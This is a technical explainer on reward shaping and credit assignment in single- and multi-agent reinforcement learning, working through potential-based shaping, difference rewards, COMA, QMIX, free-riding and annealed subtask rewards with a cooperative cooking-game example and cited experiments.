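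| Moment | Steps until delivery | Future final reward | Rise since the start | Soup potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 40.4 | 0 | 0 |
| After the third onion | 25 | 47.0 | 6.6 | 9 |
| After taking the dish | 10 | 54.6 | 14.2 | 12 |
| After taking the soup | 4 | 58.0 | 17.6 | 17 |

The potential slightly overstates the value of the onions. Its main omission is the cooking time. The future reward rises by about 7 points while the cooks wait, but the potential stays the same. The designer could add some credit for each step the soup has cooked, since the cooking time is part of the state.

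### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potential as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this need not change the best policy if the added reward is

*F* = γΦₜ₊₁(*s*′) − Φₜ(*s*)

Here Φₜ is the potential in use when the agents leave the old state, and Φₜ₊₁ is the one in use when they arrive in the new state. The potential of each state they visit is then added once and subtracted once, as before.

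Suppose the cooks have a dish ready and a potential of 12, and the designer then raises the credit for the dish so that the same state has a potential of 15. If the cooks wait on the next step, the formula gives them 0.99 × 15 − 12 = 2.85 points. They have now received 15 points of credit in advance, and the formula will later subtract 15. If the program used the new potential in both terms, it would later subtract 15 after giving them only 12.

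This mistake is easy to make with algorithms that store past steps and learn from them again later. According to Bahrpeyma, combining the old potential for the first state with a recalculated one for the second breaks the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Recalculating both with the current potential restores the ordinary form, but the algorithm then has to learn a new set of rewards each time the potential is revised.

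The result also depends on what makes the potential change. If it follows a timetable fixed in advance, we only need to add the time to the state. If it depends on the learner's own estimates, the proof applies only to a larger problem in which those estimates are part of the state. Bahrpeyma stresses that this doesn't establish that the best policy in the original kitchen stays the same. Wiewiora's shortcut also fails, because one set of initial estimates cannot replace a potential that keeps changing.

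### Turning any reward into a potential

Many designers find it easier to name an action they want than to assign a number to every state. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method meant to accept any such advice without changing the best policy. It uses a potential, learned during training, that depends on the action as well as the state.

The idea is to choose the potential so that the shaping reward comes out equal to the advice. If *A* is the reward the adviser wants to give, the program tries to learn a potential for which, on average,

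Φ(*s*, *a*) = −*A*(*s*, *a*) + γΦ(*s*′, *a*′)

where *a*′ is the agent's next action. Rearranging gives γΦ(*s*′, *a*′) − Φ(*s*, *a*) = *A*(*s*, *a*), so once the program has learned the potential, the agent receives the advice as its shaping reward.

That is suspicious, because it would seem to make every reward harmless, including points for playing with dishes. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identifies the error. When the potential depends on the action, shaping lowers the value of each action by a different amount, so it can change which action looks best. To recover the right choice, the agent has to add the potential back before comparing actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues added back the potential's initial value, which was zero, but Behboudian and colleagues proved that the agent needs its current value.

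The test used a grid of four squares, where the agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and the adviser gave it 1 point for each move away from the goal. The corrected method learned the best route, but the original did not, even with more random exploration.

But when the adviser instead rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Good advice makes the learned potential more and more negative for the recommended actions. The agent adds back the latest value, which is lower than the values it used to calculate the earlier shaping rewards, so it discourages the recommended actions. Behboudian and colleagues' alternative leaves the reward alone and uses the advice directly when choosing actions, fading it out during training.

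### Correcting a bonus for each action

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the total bonus depend on what the agent does. Its method, ADOPS, changes a bonus only when the bonus would make a worse action look at least as good as the policy's average, or a good action look worse than that average. ADOPS separately estimates the future final reward and the future bonus.

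Suppose a cook is equally likely to deliver a soup now or fetch a spare dish first. The expected final reward is 18 points for delivering now and 17 for fetching the dish first, but the dish also earns a bonus of 3, which makes fetching it look better, by 20 points to 18. The cook's average total is 19 points, with 17.5 from the final reward and 1.5 from the bonus. ADOPS cuts the dish bonus to just under 2, so fetching the dish totals just under 19, and adds a bonus of 1 for delivering now, which raises that total to 19. Delivering now is then the better choice, though fetching the dish still earns a bonus.

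These bonuses cannot come from an ordinary potential, because their total depends on the action. They do not contradict Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem, because ADOPS uses estimates of which actions are better in this particular task. The proof assumes that these estimates are good enough and that training never settles on a policy that could be clearly improved by changing one action in one state.

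Forbes and colleagues tried the method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents usually need a bonus for exploring. An earlier method by some of the same researchers let the agent collect exploration bonuses and subtracted them at the end of the episode, but agents trained with it never scored a point in this game. The subtraction has to grow with time to offset discounting. At a discount factor of 0.99, canceling a 1-point bonus from the first step would take about 55 points after 400 steps and about 23,000 after 1,000. The soup potential avoids this growth by adjusting for discounting at every step.

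All three versions of the new method scored higher on average than the unmodified exploration bonus, but the difference was statistically significant for only one. That version introduced the corrections gradually, so it trained mostly without the full guarantee. The results also come from a single game.

### What a limited training run learns

All these guarantees concern the best policy. A real training run stops long before the agents have tried everything, and the theory is little help in predicting what they will have learned by then.

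Müller and Kudenko demonstrated this by adding a constant to the potential. In theory, the constant doesn't change which policy is best, as long as the last potential remains zero. In training, it changes the reward for every ordinary step. For example, if the designer adds 100 to every soup potential, the reward for each of these steps falls by 1 point at γ = 0.99. The first onion then earns 1.97 points instead of 2.97, and each step spent waiting loses at least 1 point.

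Müller and Kudenko worked out which constant would cancel the mismatch between the agent's rewards and its starting estimates. They then tested different constants on a grid where the potential gave every agent the same perfect information about which squares were closer to the goal. When only the goal gave a reward, agents with the right constant quickly learned the best route, while agents with the wrong one did not learn it within 250,000 steps.

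When the agent lost 1 point at every step, even the right constant gave mixed results. Some runs learned quickly, but others kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had run out of time. The constant had made all the potentials strongly negative. The rule that protects the best policy resets the last potential to zero, so the agent received a large reward wherever it was when time ran out. Müller and Kudenko expect those runs to recover eventually, but only after much longer training.

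They found similar effects with neural networks. An agent balancing a pole on a cart did better with shaping than without it when the constant made the reward per step smaller or left it unchanged. When the constant made the reward larger, the agent hardly learned to balance at all. In another task, where a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley, only two of the constants they tried led to reliable success.

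Because of discounting, a small step forward can also earn a negative reward. At γ = 0.99, this happens when the potential rises from 9 by less than about 0.09. If the designer adds credit for cooking time, that credit therefore has to rise by more than this amount per step for waiting to earn a positive reward.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) tested shaping on a harder problem, teaching a simulated humanoid robot to run. It used three common rewards, for staying upright, keeping the body at a certain height and moving the legs symmetrically. One set of robots received these rewards directly at every step, and another received them as potentials. The potentials made learning only slightly faster, but the results were much less sensitive to how the rewards were weighted, which would save the designer a lot of tuning.

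However, Jeon and colleagues left the discount factor out of the shaping term, because training was unstable with it. They paid Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) while still discounting the return by 0.99, and acknowledged that this gives up the strict guarantee. Without interest, the advance becomes a small subsidy. In a task that never ends, the added rewards sum to

−Φ(*s*₀) + (1 − γ) × (Φ(*s*₁) + γΦ(*s*₂) + γ²Φ(*s*₃) + …)

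This has the same effect on the ranking of policies as adding a reward of 1 percent of the new potential at every step. A cook holding a soup with a potential of 17 would in effect receive 0.17 points per step. If delivery ended the task, waiting would be better than delivering whenever this reward exceeded 0.2 points per step. The doubled potential of 34 would give 0.34, so it would again keep the cook from delivering.

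The same arithmetic may explain part of the robot result. Jeon and colleagues gave each potential a weight of 1, which corresponds to a direct reward with a weight of about 0.01, whereas their direct rewards had weights of 5, 2 and 1. Changing the scale of such a weak reward would probably not matter much.

The designer also has to choose a potential that guides the agent toward useful behavior. Suppose it measures how close a cook is to the serving area. The cook then loses points for fetching onions whenever the dispenser is further away, and an untrained cook may spend a long time beside the serving area with nothing to deliver. The best policy is still to make soup, but the cook might have learned it sooner without shaping. How the algorithm scores attempts also matters, because one that judges only whole episodes would give all attempts from the same start the same total shaping reward.

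## Dividing the credit among cooperating agents

When two cooks learn separately, each adjusts its policy to its own rewards. The designer therefore has to decide who gets the points for a subtask as well as how many points it is worth. Even a game with a single move shows how much this matters.

### Chop or serve

Two cooks simultaneously choose whether to chop or serve. If one chops and the other serves, they make a meal and each receive 4 points. If they choose the same job, they receive nothing. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of *b* points for chopping.

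Suppose cook A expects cook B to chop. If A serves, they make a meal. If A also chops, A only duplicates B's work. A's reward depends on how the designer pays the bonus:

| Who gets the bonus | A serves | A also chops | Chopping earns A more if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each cook who chops | 4 | *b* | *b* > 4 |
| Both cooks, for every chop | 4 + *b* | 2*b* | *b* > 4 |
| The choppers, who split a single bonus | 4 | *b*/2 | *b* > 8 |
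| Both cooks, once, if anyone chops | 4 + *b* | *b* | never |

In the first two schemes, an unneeded second chop earns as much as the first. Giving the bonus to the whole team doesn't help if the team still earns it for every chop. To avoid rewarding redundant work, the designer has to give the bonus for the result, chopped food, and only once.

The standard kitchen rewards come closest to the split bonus. A pot holds three onions, so two cooks who race to fill it share 9 points, and a cook who arrives with a fourth onion gets nothing. Yu and colleagues' condition on dishes has a similar effect, because a second dish for the same soup earns no reward.

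A single program that controlled both cooks and added up their rewards would prefer two choppers only if *b* were above 8 with a bonus for each chopper, and would never prefer them with a split bonus. Cooks that learn separately can therefore go wrong under a reward that would be harmless for one decision-maker.

The thresholds also assume that B always chops. Early in training, B acts more or less at random. With a bonus of 2 paid once to both cooks, chopping earns A an average of 4 points and serving earns 3. The same is true for B, so both cooks learn to chop more often. Serving is better only when the partner chops more than 60 percent of the time, or more than 75 percent if each chopper gets its own bonus.

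Rewarding the whole team once is the safest of the four schemes, but an agent can learn little about its own contribution from a team reward, and even less as the team grows. If ten agents each add an independent random amount with the same variance to the team's score, the score has ten times the variance of one agent's share, so an agent needs about ten times as many episodes to detect the effect of its own actions.

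### From individual to team reward in *Dota 2*

OpenAI dealt with this trade-off in OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that learned the video game *Dota 2* and beat the world champions in 2019. The agents earned many small rewards on the way to winning, and a parameter called team spirit determined how far they shared them. With team spirit *k*, each agent received

(1 − *k*) × its own reward + *k* × the team's average reward

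OpenAI started with a low value and raised it during training. The agents could first learn basic skills from their own rewards, which were less noisy, and later learn to put the team first.

In the chop-and-serve game, team spirit raises the threshold for each chopper's bonus from 4 to 8/(2 − *k*), which is about 5.3 at *k* = 0.5 and 8 at *k* = 1. Sharing makes duplicate chopping less attractive, but a large enough bonus still distorts the game because the second chop raises the team's average.

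The cooks share the final reward, so averaging changes only how they divide the bonus. If agents have conflicting goals, averaging can change the problem. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if they both cooperated. If each player receives the sum of both rewards, cooperation becomes the only stable outcome. The designer may want this, but the paper argues that the designer should report the game with summed rewards as a different problem, not as a faster way to solve the original one.

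### Rewarding an agent's own contribution

A difference reward keeps the team's outcome as the standard but removes whatever would have happened without the agent:

*Dᵢ* = *G*(*z*) − *G*(*z*₋ᵢ)

Here *G*(*z*) is the team's outcome and *G*(*z*₋ᵢ) is what the outcome would have been without agent *i*'s contribution. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed the idea in 1999. Researchers have since applied it to traffic congestion, network security and sensor networks, according to *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019).

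Suppose the team earns 4 points for a meal and a single bonus of 2 if anyone chops. Cook A's difference reward is then:

| Choices | Team outcome | Outcome without A | A's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chops, B serves | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A serves, B chops | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Both chop | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Both serve | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both cooks chop, A's work is redundant, so its difference reward is 0, whereas the team reward would have given it 2 points. A's best choice is the same under both rewards. If B chops, for example, A raises both rewards by 4 by switching from chopping to serving. In a one-move game, changing A's action always changes both rewards by the same amount, because it cannot affect the score the team would get without A.

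But when agents duplicate each other's work, each can get no credit for it. Suppose a third cook joins, and two of the three chop while the other serves. The meal needs one server and at least one chopper. Removing either chopper leaves the outcome unchanged, so both get a difference reward of zero, even though the meal needs one of them. Shapley values, another way of dividing credit, avoid this by averaging what an agent adds when it joins the team over every order in which the team could have formed.

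The designer also needs to know what would have happened without the agent. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) explains that this requires either the complete reward function or a simulator that the program can reset and rerun. The program has to replace the missing action with a default, which can be difficult to choose. One alternative is to average over the actions the agent might have taken under its current policy.

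Difference rewards can also fail to credit earlier work in tasks with many steps. Suppose the kitchen program calculates each cook's reward at every time step by comparing what happened with what would have happened if that cook had done nothing on that step. A cook who delivers a soup gets the full 20 points. Its partner, who put in the onions, gets nothing, because the soup would have arrived whatever the partner did on that step. The partner also got nothing when it placed the onions. The cooks would then compete to deliver soups and have little reason to prepare them for each other. To give the partner credit, the program would have to remove the partner's actions from the whole episode when calculating the difference.

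*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) uses one-step differences in a task that suits them better, because fighting a fire has an immediate, measurable effect, while an onion doesn't affect the score until someone serves the soup. A program replays each step of a simulated wildfire without one agent's water or other suppression, and rewards the agent for the difference. The learning algorithm adds up later rewards as usual, so an agent also gets credit for moving towards a fire that it then helps to put out.

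### Changing the estimate instead of the reward

Other methods leave the team reward as it is and change how the learning algorithm uses it. One of the best known is COMA, short for Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. During training, a central critic, which sees what all the agents do, estimates the team's return for each combination of actions. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the resulting advantage for agent *i*, which in simplified notation is

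*Aᵢ* = *Q*(*s*, **a**) − Σ π*ᵢ*(*a*′) *Q*(*s*, (**a**₋ᵢ, *a*′))

The first term is the estimated return for the actions all the agents took. The second is the average estimated return if agent *i* resampled its action from its current policy π*ᵢ* while the other agents' actions stayed the same.

Suppose B chops, there is no bonus, and A currently chops 70 percent of the time. The critic estimates a return of 4 if A serves and 0 if A chops, so the average is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. Subtracting this average gives serving an advantage of 2.8 and chopping −1.2, so the update makes A serve more often. The two advantages add up to zero when weighted by how often A chooses each action, so the subtraction makes learning less noisy without favouring any action on average.

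Because the critic estimates the return for the rest of the episode, COMA can in principle credit a cook for adding an onion to a soup that its partner delivers much later. But the critic must first learn that onions lead to soup, which is hard if the cooks have never delivered a soup.

QMIX, which Tabish Rashid and colleagues also introduced in 2018, gives each agent its own estimate of how good its actions are. A second network combines these into an estimate for the whole team, restricted so that raising one agent's estimate never lowers the team's. Each agent can then choose its own highest-rated action, and the combined choice also has the highest team estimate.

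This restriction is a poor fit for the chop-and-serve game. A should prefer chopping if B serves and serving if B chops, but A's own estimate has to rank the two actions before A knows what B will do. If QMIX is trained on all four combinations equally often, its closest approximation gives one of the successful combinations its true value of 4 and the other three 4/3 each. This undervalues the other successful combination, but the cooks still choose one that works.

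Neither method corrects a bad bonus. If both cooks get 5 points for every chop, two choppers earn 10 points each, while a chopper and a server earn 9 each. COMA would correctly calculate that A should chop too. A difference reward would also favour a second chopper, by 5 points to 4, because a second chop adds more to the team's shaped score than serving does.

### Which arrangement the agents learn

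Potential-based shaping removes this kind of distortion, but when several agents learn, the guarantee is about Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can increase its own return by changing only its own policy. In symbols, for every agent *i* and every alternative policy π*ᵢ*,

*Jᵢ*(π*ᵢ*\*, π₋ᵢ\*) ≥ *Jᵢ*(π*ᵢ*, π₋ᵢ\*)

where *Jᵢ* is the agent's expected return and π₋ᵢ\* stands for the others' equilibrium policies. In the chop-and-serve game without a bonus, one cook chopping while the other serves is an equilibrium. So is each cook choosing at random with equal probability. That arrangement makes a meal only half the time, but neither cook can do better by changing its policy alone.

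Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2011 that potential-based shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged, no matter how many agents receive it. The single-agent proof applies to each agent in turn, because in an equilibrium no agent can do better by changing its own policy while its partners' policies stay fixed. According to Grześ, another group independently proved a more general version in which each agent can have its own potential.

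But the agents may learn a different equilibrium than they would without shaping. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with a game in which the first agent chooses between a safe path, which always earns 9 points, and a risky one. On the risky path, the agents earn 10 points if they choose the same action and lose 10 if they don't. If one agent acts at random, the risky path earns an average of zero, and it beats the safe path only when the agents match more than 95 percent of the time.

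They ran 100,000 episodes of Q-learning and repeated the experiment 100 times for each reward:

| Added reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | the best equilibrium 72% of the time |
| Potential that favours matching | the best equilibrium 100% of the time |
| Potential that favours a mismatch | the safe path, and never the best equilibrium |
| Direct bonus for a mismatch | to choose different actions |

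After 2,000 episodes, agents with the good potential were more likely to match than agents without shaping ever became. The bad potential never led the agents to settle on a mismatch, because a mismatch is not an equilibrium, but it made them avoid the risky path.

The direct bonus did change the equilibria. It gave agents 10 points for entering the risky path and 30 for a mismatch, so a mismatch earned 30 points in total, compared with 20 for a match. The bad potential of the mismatch state was only 15, so the experiment does not compare the two kinds of reward at the same size. A direct bonus of 15 for a mismatch would have left matching ahead, by 20 points to 15.

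The rule about the final potential also applies to teams. Grześ used the same game to argue that a nonzero potential at the end of an episode can create a new equilibrium. For example, if the game ended as soon as the agents mismatched and they kept a potential of 30, they would net 20 points, compared with only 10 for a match whose potential is zero.

*ARMS* (2026) gives a different condition for keeping the equilibria. In tasks without randomness, it is enough for each agent's new reward to rank all possible episodes in the same order as the original reward. With randomness, the order alone is not enough, because an agent deciding whether to take the risky path has to know how much worse a mismatch is than the safe path.

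### Credit for each agent's own task

*Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate potential for each agent. The agents move around a grid of rooms whose doors open only while an agent stands on the matching button. At the start of each episode, every agent gets a task, such as reaching token 6 and then token 8. A finite automaton, which is a set of stages with rules for moving from one to the next, represents each task and tracks how much of it remains.

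The team earns 1 point when all the agents have completed their tasks. Yalcinkaya and colleagues warn that simply rewarding each agent for its own task would prevent cooperation, since an agent would gain nothing by holding a door for someone else. They therefore set an agent's potential to 1 if its own task is complete and 0 otherwise. With their discount factor of 0.99, an agent gains 0.99 points when it finishes its task and then loses 0.01 points on every step it waits for the others. It can still earn the team's point.

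Some agents have no task of their own. Their potential is 1 from the start, so they can gain no partial credit and earn a positive reward only if the team succeeds. In one example, such an agent stood on a button so that its partner could take a shortcut through a door, then kept out of the partner's way. In another, two agents who both needed to enter a room took turns holding the door open.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Yalcinkaya and colleagues trained agents with every combination of three features: the potential-based reward, continuous information about how much of each task remained, and a network trained in advance to represent the tasks. They used two layouts for two agents and two layouts for four agents, with five training runs of each version. No version without the potential-based reward got beyond a poor solution.

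In the two-agent layouts, agents that had to remember their own progress never succeeded more than half the time, even with the shaping reward. The network trained in advance helped more in larger teams. In one four-agent layout, teams with both shaping and this network completed 74 percent of tasks of the kind they had trained on, while teams that had shaping but learned to represent the tasks during training completed 57 percent. In the corresponding two-agent layout, the network did not improve results, and teams succeeded 82 percent of the time with it and 86 percent without it.

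The published formula does not set the potential back to zero when an episode ends. If the program follows the formula exactly, an agent that has finished its own task keeps the credit even when the team fails. The credit is then a bonus for finishing that task, and the guarantee about equilibria no longer strictly applies. An agent might choose to make sure of its own task rather than help a partner and risk failure for both.

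### When agents leave the work to others

An idle cook may not have learned that its work helps. If working carries a penalty, the cook may instead have learned that it gets more reward by leaving the work to its partner, which is called free-riding. The two problems need different solutions, because estimating each cook's contribution more accurately will not make a cook work if it really does get more reward by idling.

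Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, studied games where each agent receives a shared reward minus a private cost for its own effort. In one example, both players receive 1 point if at least one of them works, and working costs 0.4. If one player always works, the other does best by idling, because it gets 1 point instead of 0.6. The worker has no reason to stop, since it would then get nothing, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Qu and colleagues measure the free-riding as the difference between the players' costs, here 0.4.

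Rewards of this form have a shared part plus a part that depends only on the agent's own action. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes them as well suited to separate learning, because a common type of algorithm converges to a Nash equilibrium. But one player may do all the work in that equilibrium. The bonus for each chopper also has this form, and once it exceeds 4, the only equilibrium is for both cooks to chop.

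Qu and colleagues' solution is to make agents cautious about their partners. When an agent evaluates a policy, it assumes that an imaginary adversary can make the partner behave worse, but is penalised for moving too far from the partner's actual behaviour. A parameter τ controls the adversary's strength, and higher values make the agent more cautious.

If the partner works 95 percent of the time, idling earns 0.95 points on average and working earns 0.6 for certain, so an ordinary agent idles. At τ = 10, the adversary reduces the value of idling to about 0.30. It cannot reduce the value of working, because the agent's own work is enough to earn the shared point, so the cautious agent works.

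For two-player games with a symmetric shared reward and equal costs, Qu and colleagues proved that free-riding greater than δ is impossible at equilibrium if

τ > *C*/δ²

where *C* is a constant that depends on the game. To guarantee half as much free-riding, the designer may therefore need four times as much caution.

Caution can also improve the result for everyone. In another of their examples, two robots push an object to a target, and each is penalized for its own effort. Ordinary agents each supply a third of the force needed, or two-thirds together. Both would be better off if each supplied two-fifths. Moderate caution can bring them to exactly that level, but too much makes them push harder than is worthwhile.

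Qu and colleagues turned this into a training method by giving each agent a learned adversary that takes the partner's place. They compared it with a standard algorithm on a simplified kitchen where the team gets 1 point for picking up an onion and 10 for placing it in a pot. Each cook loses 0.2 points when it moves and 2 when it collides with its partner. With the standard algorithm, one cook always learned to avoid moving while the other did the work. These pairs scored well, but two idle cooks from different pairs achieved little when put together. With their cautious method at τ = 10, both cooks contributed, and they scored higher with training partners and new ones alike.

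Unlike the standard kitchen, this one penalizes movement, so the result does not show that free-riding is common under the standard rewards. The team also earns points only for handling onions, so the experiment cannot show whether less free-riding leads to more soup.

In a game of tag, where two agents chase a third, the cautious agents did slightly worse with their training partners but better with new ones. Qu and colleagues also tried the method on pairs of language models that discussed school mathematics problems. The share of problems that both models answered correctly rose from 71.1 to 84.8 percent in one combination of models, and by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points in the other five.

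### Dividing credit with a language model

A designer can have a program search for subtask rewards instead of setting them by hand. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) used a language model to write short programs that give each cook its own subtask rewards. The model wrote four programs for each of four floor plans. Urgun and Gungor trained a new pair of cooks with each program and scored the cooks by their final reward alone. The language model then received the results and wrote four more programs. Automatic checks rejected programs that did not run properly and limited the size of the rewards.

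The language model also received three measurements of how the cooks had shared the credit and the work. One was the imbalance between their added rewards, which for two cooks is

|*S*₁ − *S*₂| / (|*S*₁| + |*S*₂|)

where *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the totals that each cook earned. The standard rewards can be very unequal by this measure. In Forced Coordination, one cook can reach the onions and dishes and the other can reach the pots. For each soup, the first cook gets 3 points for the dish but nothing for passing the onions, and the second gets 14 for placing the onions and picking up the soup, so the imbalance is 11/17, or about 0.65. Urgun and Gungor found that the imbalance fell substantially in this kitchen between the first and second sets of programs.

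The second measurement was the correlation between the two cooks' added rewards, and the third was how closely one cook's actions depended on the other's. The correlation can be high even when the cooks duplicate work. If both cooks get the bonus for every chop, their added rewards are identical, but a large bonus still leads both of them to chop. Choosing the programs by final reward protects against this, because a program that encourages redundant work is chosen only if the cooks still deliver more soup with it than with the other programs.

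The average final reward per 200-step episode rose in all four kitchens:

| Floor plan | Final reward only | First set of programs | Second set of programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

Urgun and Gungor report that deliveries in Coordination Ring rose nearly twelvefold, from 0.15 to 7.65 per episode, but that rise would be 51-fold. The 0.15 is probably a misprint, because a final reward of 13 at 20 points per soup corresponds to 0.65 deliveries, and a rise from 0.65 to 7.65 is nearly twelvefold.

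The improvement in Coordination Ring is large, but the comparison favours the generated rewards. Urgun and Gungor selected the best of several programs, and they report variation across test episodes, not across repeated training runs. The baseline cooks also received no subtask rewards. The experiment shows that the generated rewards work better than the final reward alone, but it doesn't compare them with the standard subtask rewards.

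## Changing the weight during training

The best weight for subtask rewards may change as the cooks learn. Untrained cooks need partial credit to find the recipe. Once a pair delivers soup regularly, it can learn most of the rest from the final reward, and a large weight mainly adds a risk of distortion. Many designers therefore anneal the weight, reducing it on a schedule during training.

### From full weight to zero

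The designer chooses a starting weight *w*₀, the time step *T* at which the weight reaches zero, and the total length of training. In the simplest schedule the weight falls in a straight line:

*w*(*t*) = *w*₀ × (1 − *t*/*T*) up to step *T*, and 0 after that

From step *T* until training ends, the agents learn from the final reward alone.

The original kitchen experiments used this schedule. For cooks who practised with copies of themselves, the weight reached zero after 2.5 million time steps on four of the five floor plans and after 3.5 million on Coordination Ring. The program updated the policy once every 12,000 steps, so the 2.5-million-step fade took about 208 updates. At the standard amounts, a pair that delivers ten soups per episode would lose about 0.8 of its 170 points of partial credit with each update. The algorithm's estimate of the expected return can adjust to this small change.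 If the designer removed all 170 points at once, the outdated estimate would be far too high, and almost every action would seem worse than expected.

The same experiments also trained populations of three cooks who practised with one another. If the two settings below count time steps in the same way, the final phase varied a lot between floor plans:

| Floor plan | Weight reaches zero | Training ends | Share of training on the final reward alone |
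|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 3 million steps | 8 million | 63% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 5 million | 11 million | 55% |
| Counter Circuit | 4 million | 6 million | 33% |
| Coordination Ring | 4 million | 5 million | 20% |
| Forced Coordination | 7 million | 8 million | 13% |

Forced Coordination kept its partial credit the longest.

### What a zero weight secures

Once the weight has faded to zero, the agents are optimizing the right objective. The bound *wB*/*R* on the success they could lose shrinks with the weight and also reaches zero. A weight that shrinks by a fixed percentage, like the one in Zheng and colleagues' phone app experiments, never reaches zero.

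Annealing can also reverse a bad incentive partway through training. The slow cook needs 80 steps to make a soup, which earns (20 + 17*w*)/80 points per step, but can earn 0.75*w* points per step by repeatedly picking up dishes. Making soup earns more once the weight *w* drops below about 0.47. If the weight falls linearly from 1 to 0 over 2.5 million steps, this happens after about 1.3 million steps.

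But the cook may not learn this. The algorithm can favour soup only if the cook still sometimes makes one, and by then the cook may choose the next move of the loop 99 percent of the time. If it were equally likely to choose the loop's move in every situation, the chance of departing from the loop for five steps in a row would be one in ten billion. The real chance is higher, because the cook's preferences are weaker in situations it seldom meets. But designers often reduce exploration during training too, and if exploration ends before the fade does, the right reward arrives too late to change the cook's behaviour much.

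In the original experiments, cooks that trained from the start with a competent simulated human developed a different early habit. On most floor plans, they let it collect the reward alone and never became good at the task. Annealed subtask rewards apparently did not prevent this. The remedy was to have the cooks practise with copies of themselves first and phase in the simulated human later.

The weight can also fade too early. Suppose a full pot leads to a delivered soup only one time in 50. Filling the pot then earns an average of 0.4 points from the final reward, compared with 9 points of partial credit at a weight of 1. If the weight drops to zero at this stage, the cooks lose more than 95 percent of their reward for handling onions. Many algorithms also give agents a small bonus for acting unpredictably, to keep them exploring. With little other reward to learn from, the cooks may drift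 back towards random behaviour and forget how to fill the pot.

The designer can tell the two errors apart by watching the subtasks and the deliveries separately:

| Measurement | Weight faded too early | Weight faded too late |
|---|---|---|
| Onions placed and dishes taken | fall as the weight falls | stay high |
| Soups delivered | never start, or start and then drop | stay flat until the weight is almost zero, or are still rising when training ends |
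| Randomness of the policy | rises again | is already low while the partial result still pays best |

The shaped return is a poor measure of progress while the weight is fading. It falls from 370 to 200 for a pair that delivers ten soups throughout, and it can fall even for a pair that is improving. A designer can also tie the schedule to deliveries, for example by holding the weight steady until most episodes include a delivery and pausing the fade whenever deliveries drop.

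### Annealed credit compared with none

Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, mainly studied a model that adapts to unfamiliar partners, but an appendix compares annealed subtask rewards with the final reward alone. They used two existing training methods. One is Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), which Yu and colleagues developed. The other, Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP), also prepares a cook by having it practise with a varied population. The average final reward with unfamiliar partners, in episodes of 200 steps, was:

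| Floor plan | HSP, final reward only | HSP, annealed | MEP, final reward only | MEP, annealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 130.9 | 134.0 | 133.5 | 127.4 |
| Bothway Coordination | 41.8 | 55.0 | 13.1 | 22.8 |
| Coordination Ring | 10.2 | 41.1 | 4.6 | 40.3 |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | −1.9 | 29.4 | 5.6 | 16.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 8.3 | 21.4 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| **Overall, as reported** | **38.8** | **56.2** | **34.0** | **41.8** |

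Overall, annealed partial credit raised the final reward by 45 percent with HSP and 23 percent with MEP. Most of the gain came from the two versions of Coordination Ring. In Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can do most of the work in its own area, partial credit made little difference, and in Counter Circuit the MEP cooks delivered almost nothing either way. (The two overall figures for the final reward alone are slightly higher than the averages of the five rows, which are 37.9 and 31.8.)

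Partial credit also made some results more consistent. On Bothway Coordination, both cooks can reach the onions and pots, but only one can reach the dishes and the serving area. HSP's reported spread there was 37 points with the final reward alone and less than 4 with annealing.

The fade lasted for all 10 million steps of training, so these cooks had no final phase without partial credit. Wang and colleagues' comparison is good evidence that temporary partial credit beats none in a difficult kitchen. But they didn't train a group with a constant weight, so we can't tell whether fading the credit out was better than leaving it in.

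### Fading advice instead of a reward

Behboudian and colleagues call their alternative to learned potentials policy-invariant explicit shaping. The agent keeps two estimates for each action. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the final reward it expects, and *H*(*s*, *a*) is the total approval it expects from the adviser from then on. Except when exploring, it chooses the action with the highest

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + ξ*H*(*s*, *a*)

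The factor ξ starts at 1 and drops by 1/*C* after each episode until it reaches zero, so a larger *C* makes the advice last longer.

In the earlier example, the cook can deliver a soup now, for 18 points, or fetch a spare dish first, for 17 points plus 3 from the advice. At first the cook fetches the dish, but once ξ falls below one third, it delivers the soup. With *C* = 50, this happens from the 35th episode onwards.

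The agent's estimate of the return includes annealed rewards, so the agent has to revise it as they disappear. Here the advice never enters *Q*, but it still affects which actions the agent tries, and so the experience from which *Q* is learned.

The agent found the best route on the four-square grid described earlier, even when the adviser rewarded moves away from the goal. It learned slightly faster with good advice than an agent without advice. The benefit was clearer on a grid of 400 squares and in balancing a pole on a cart.

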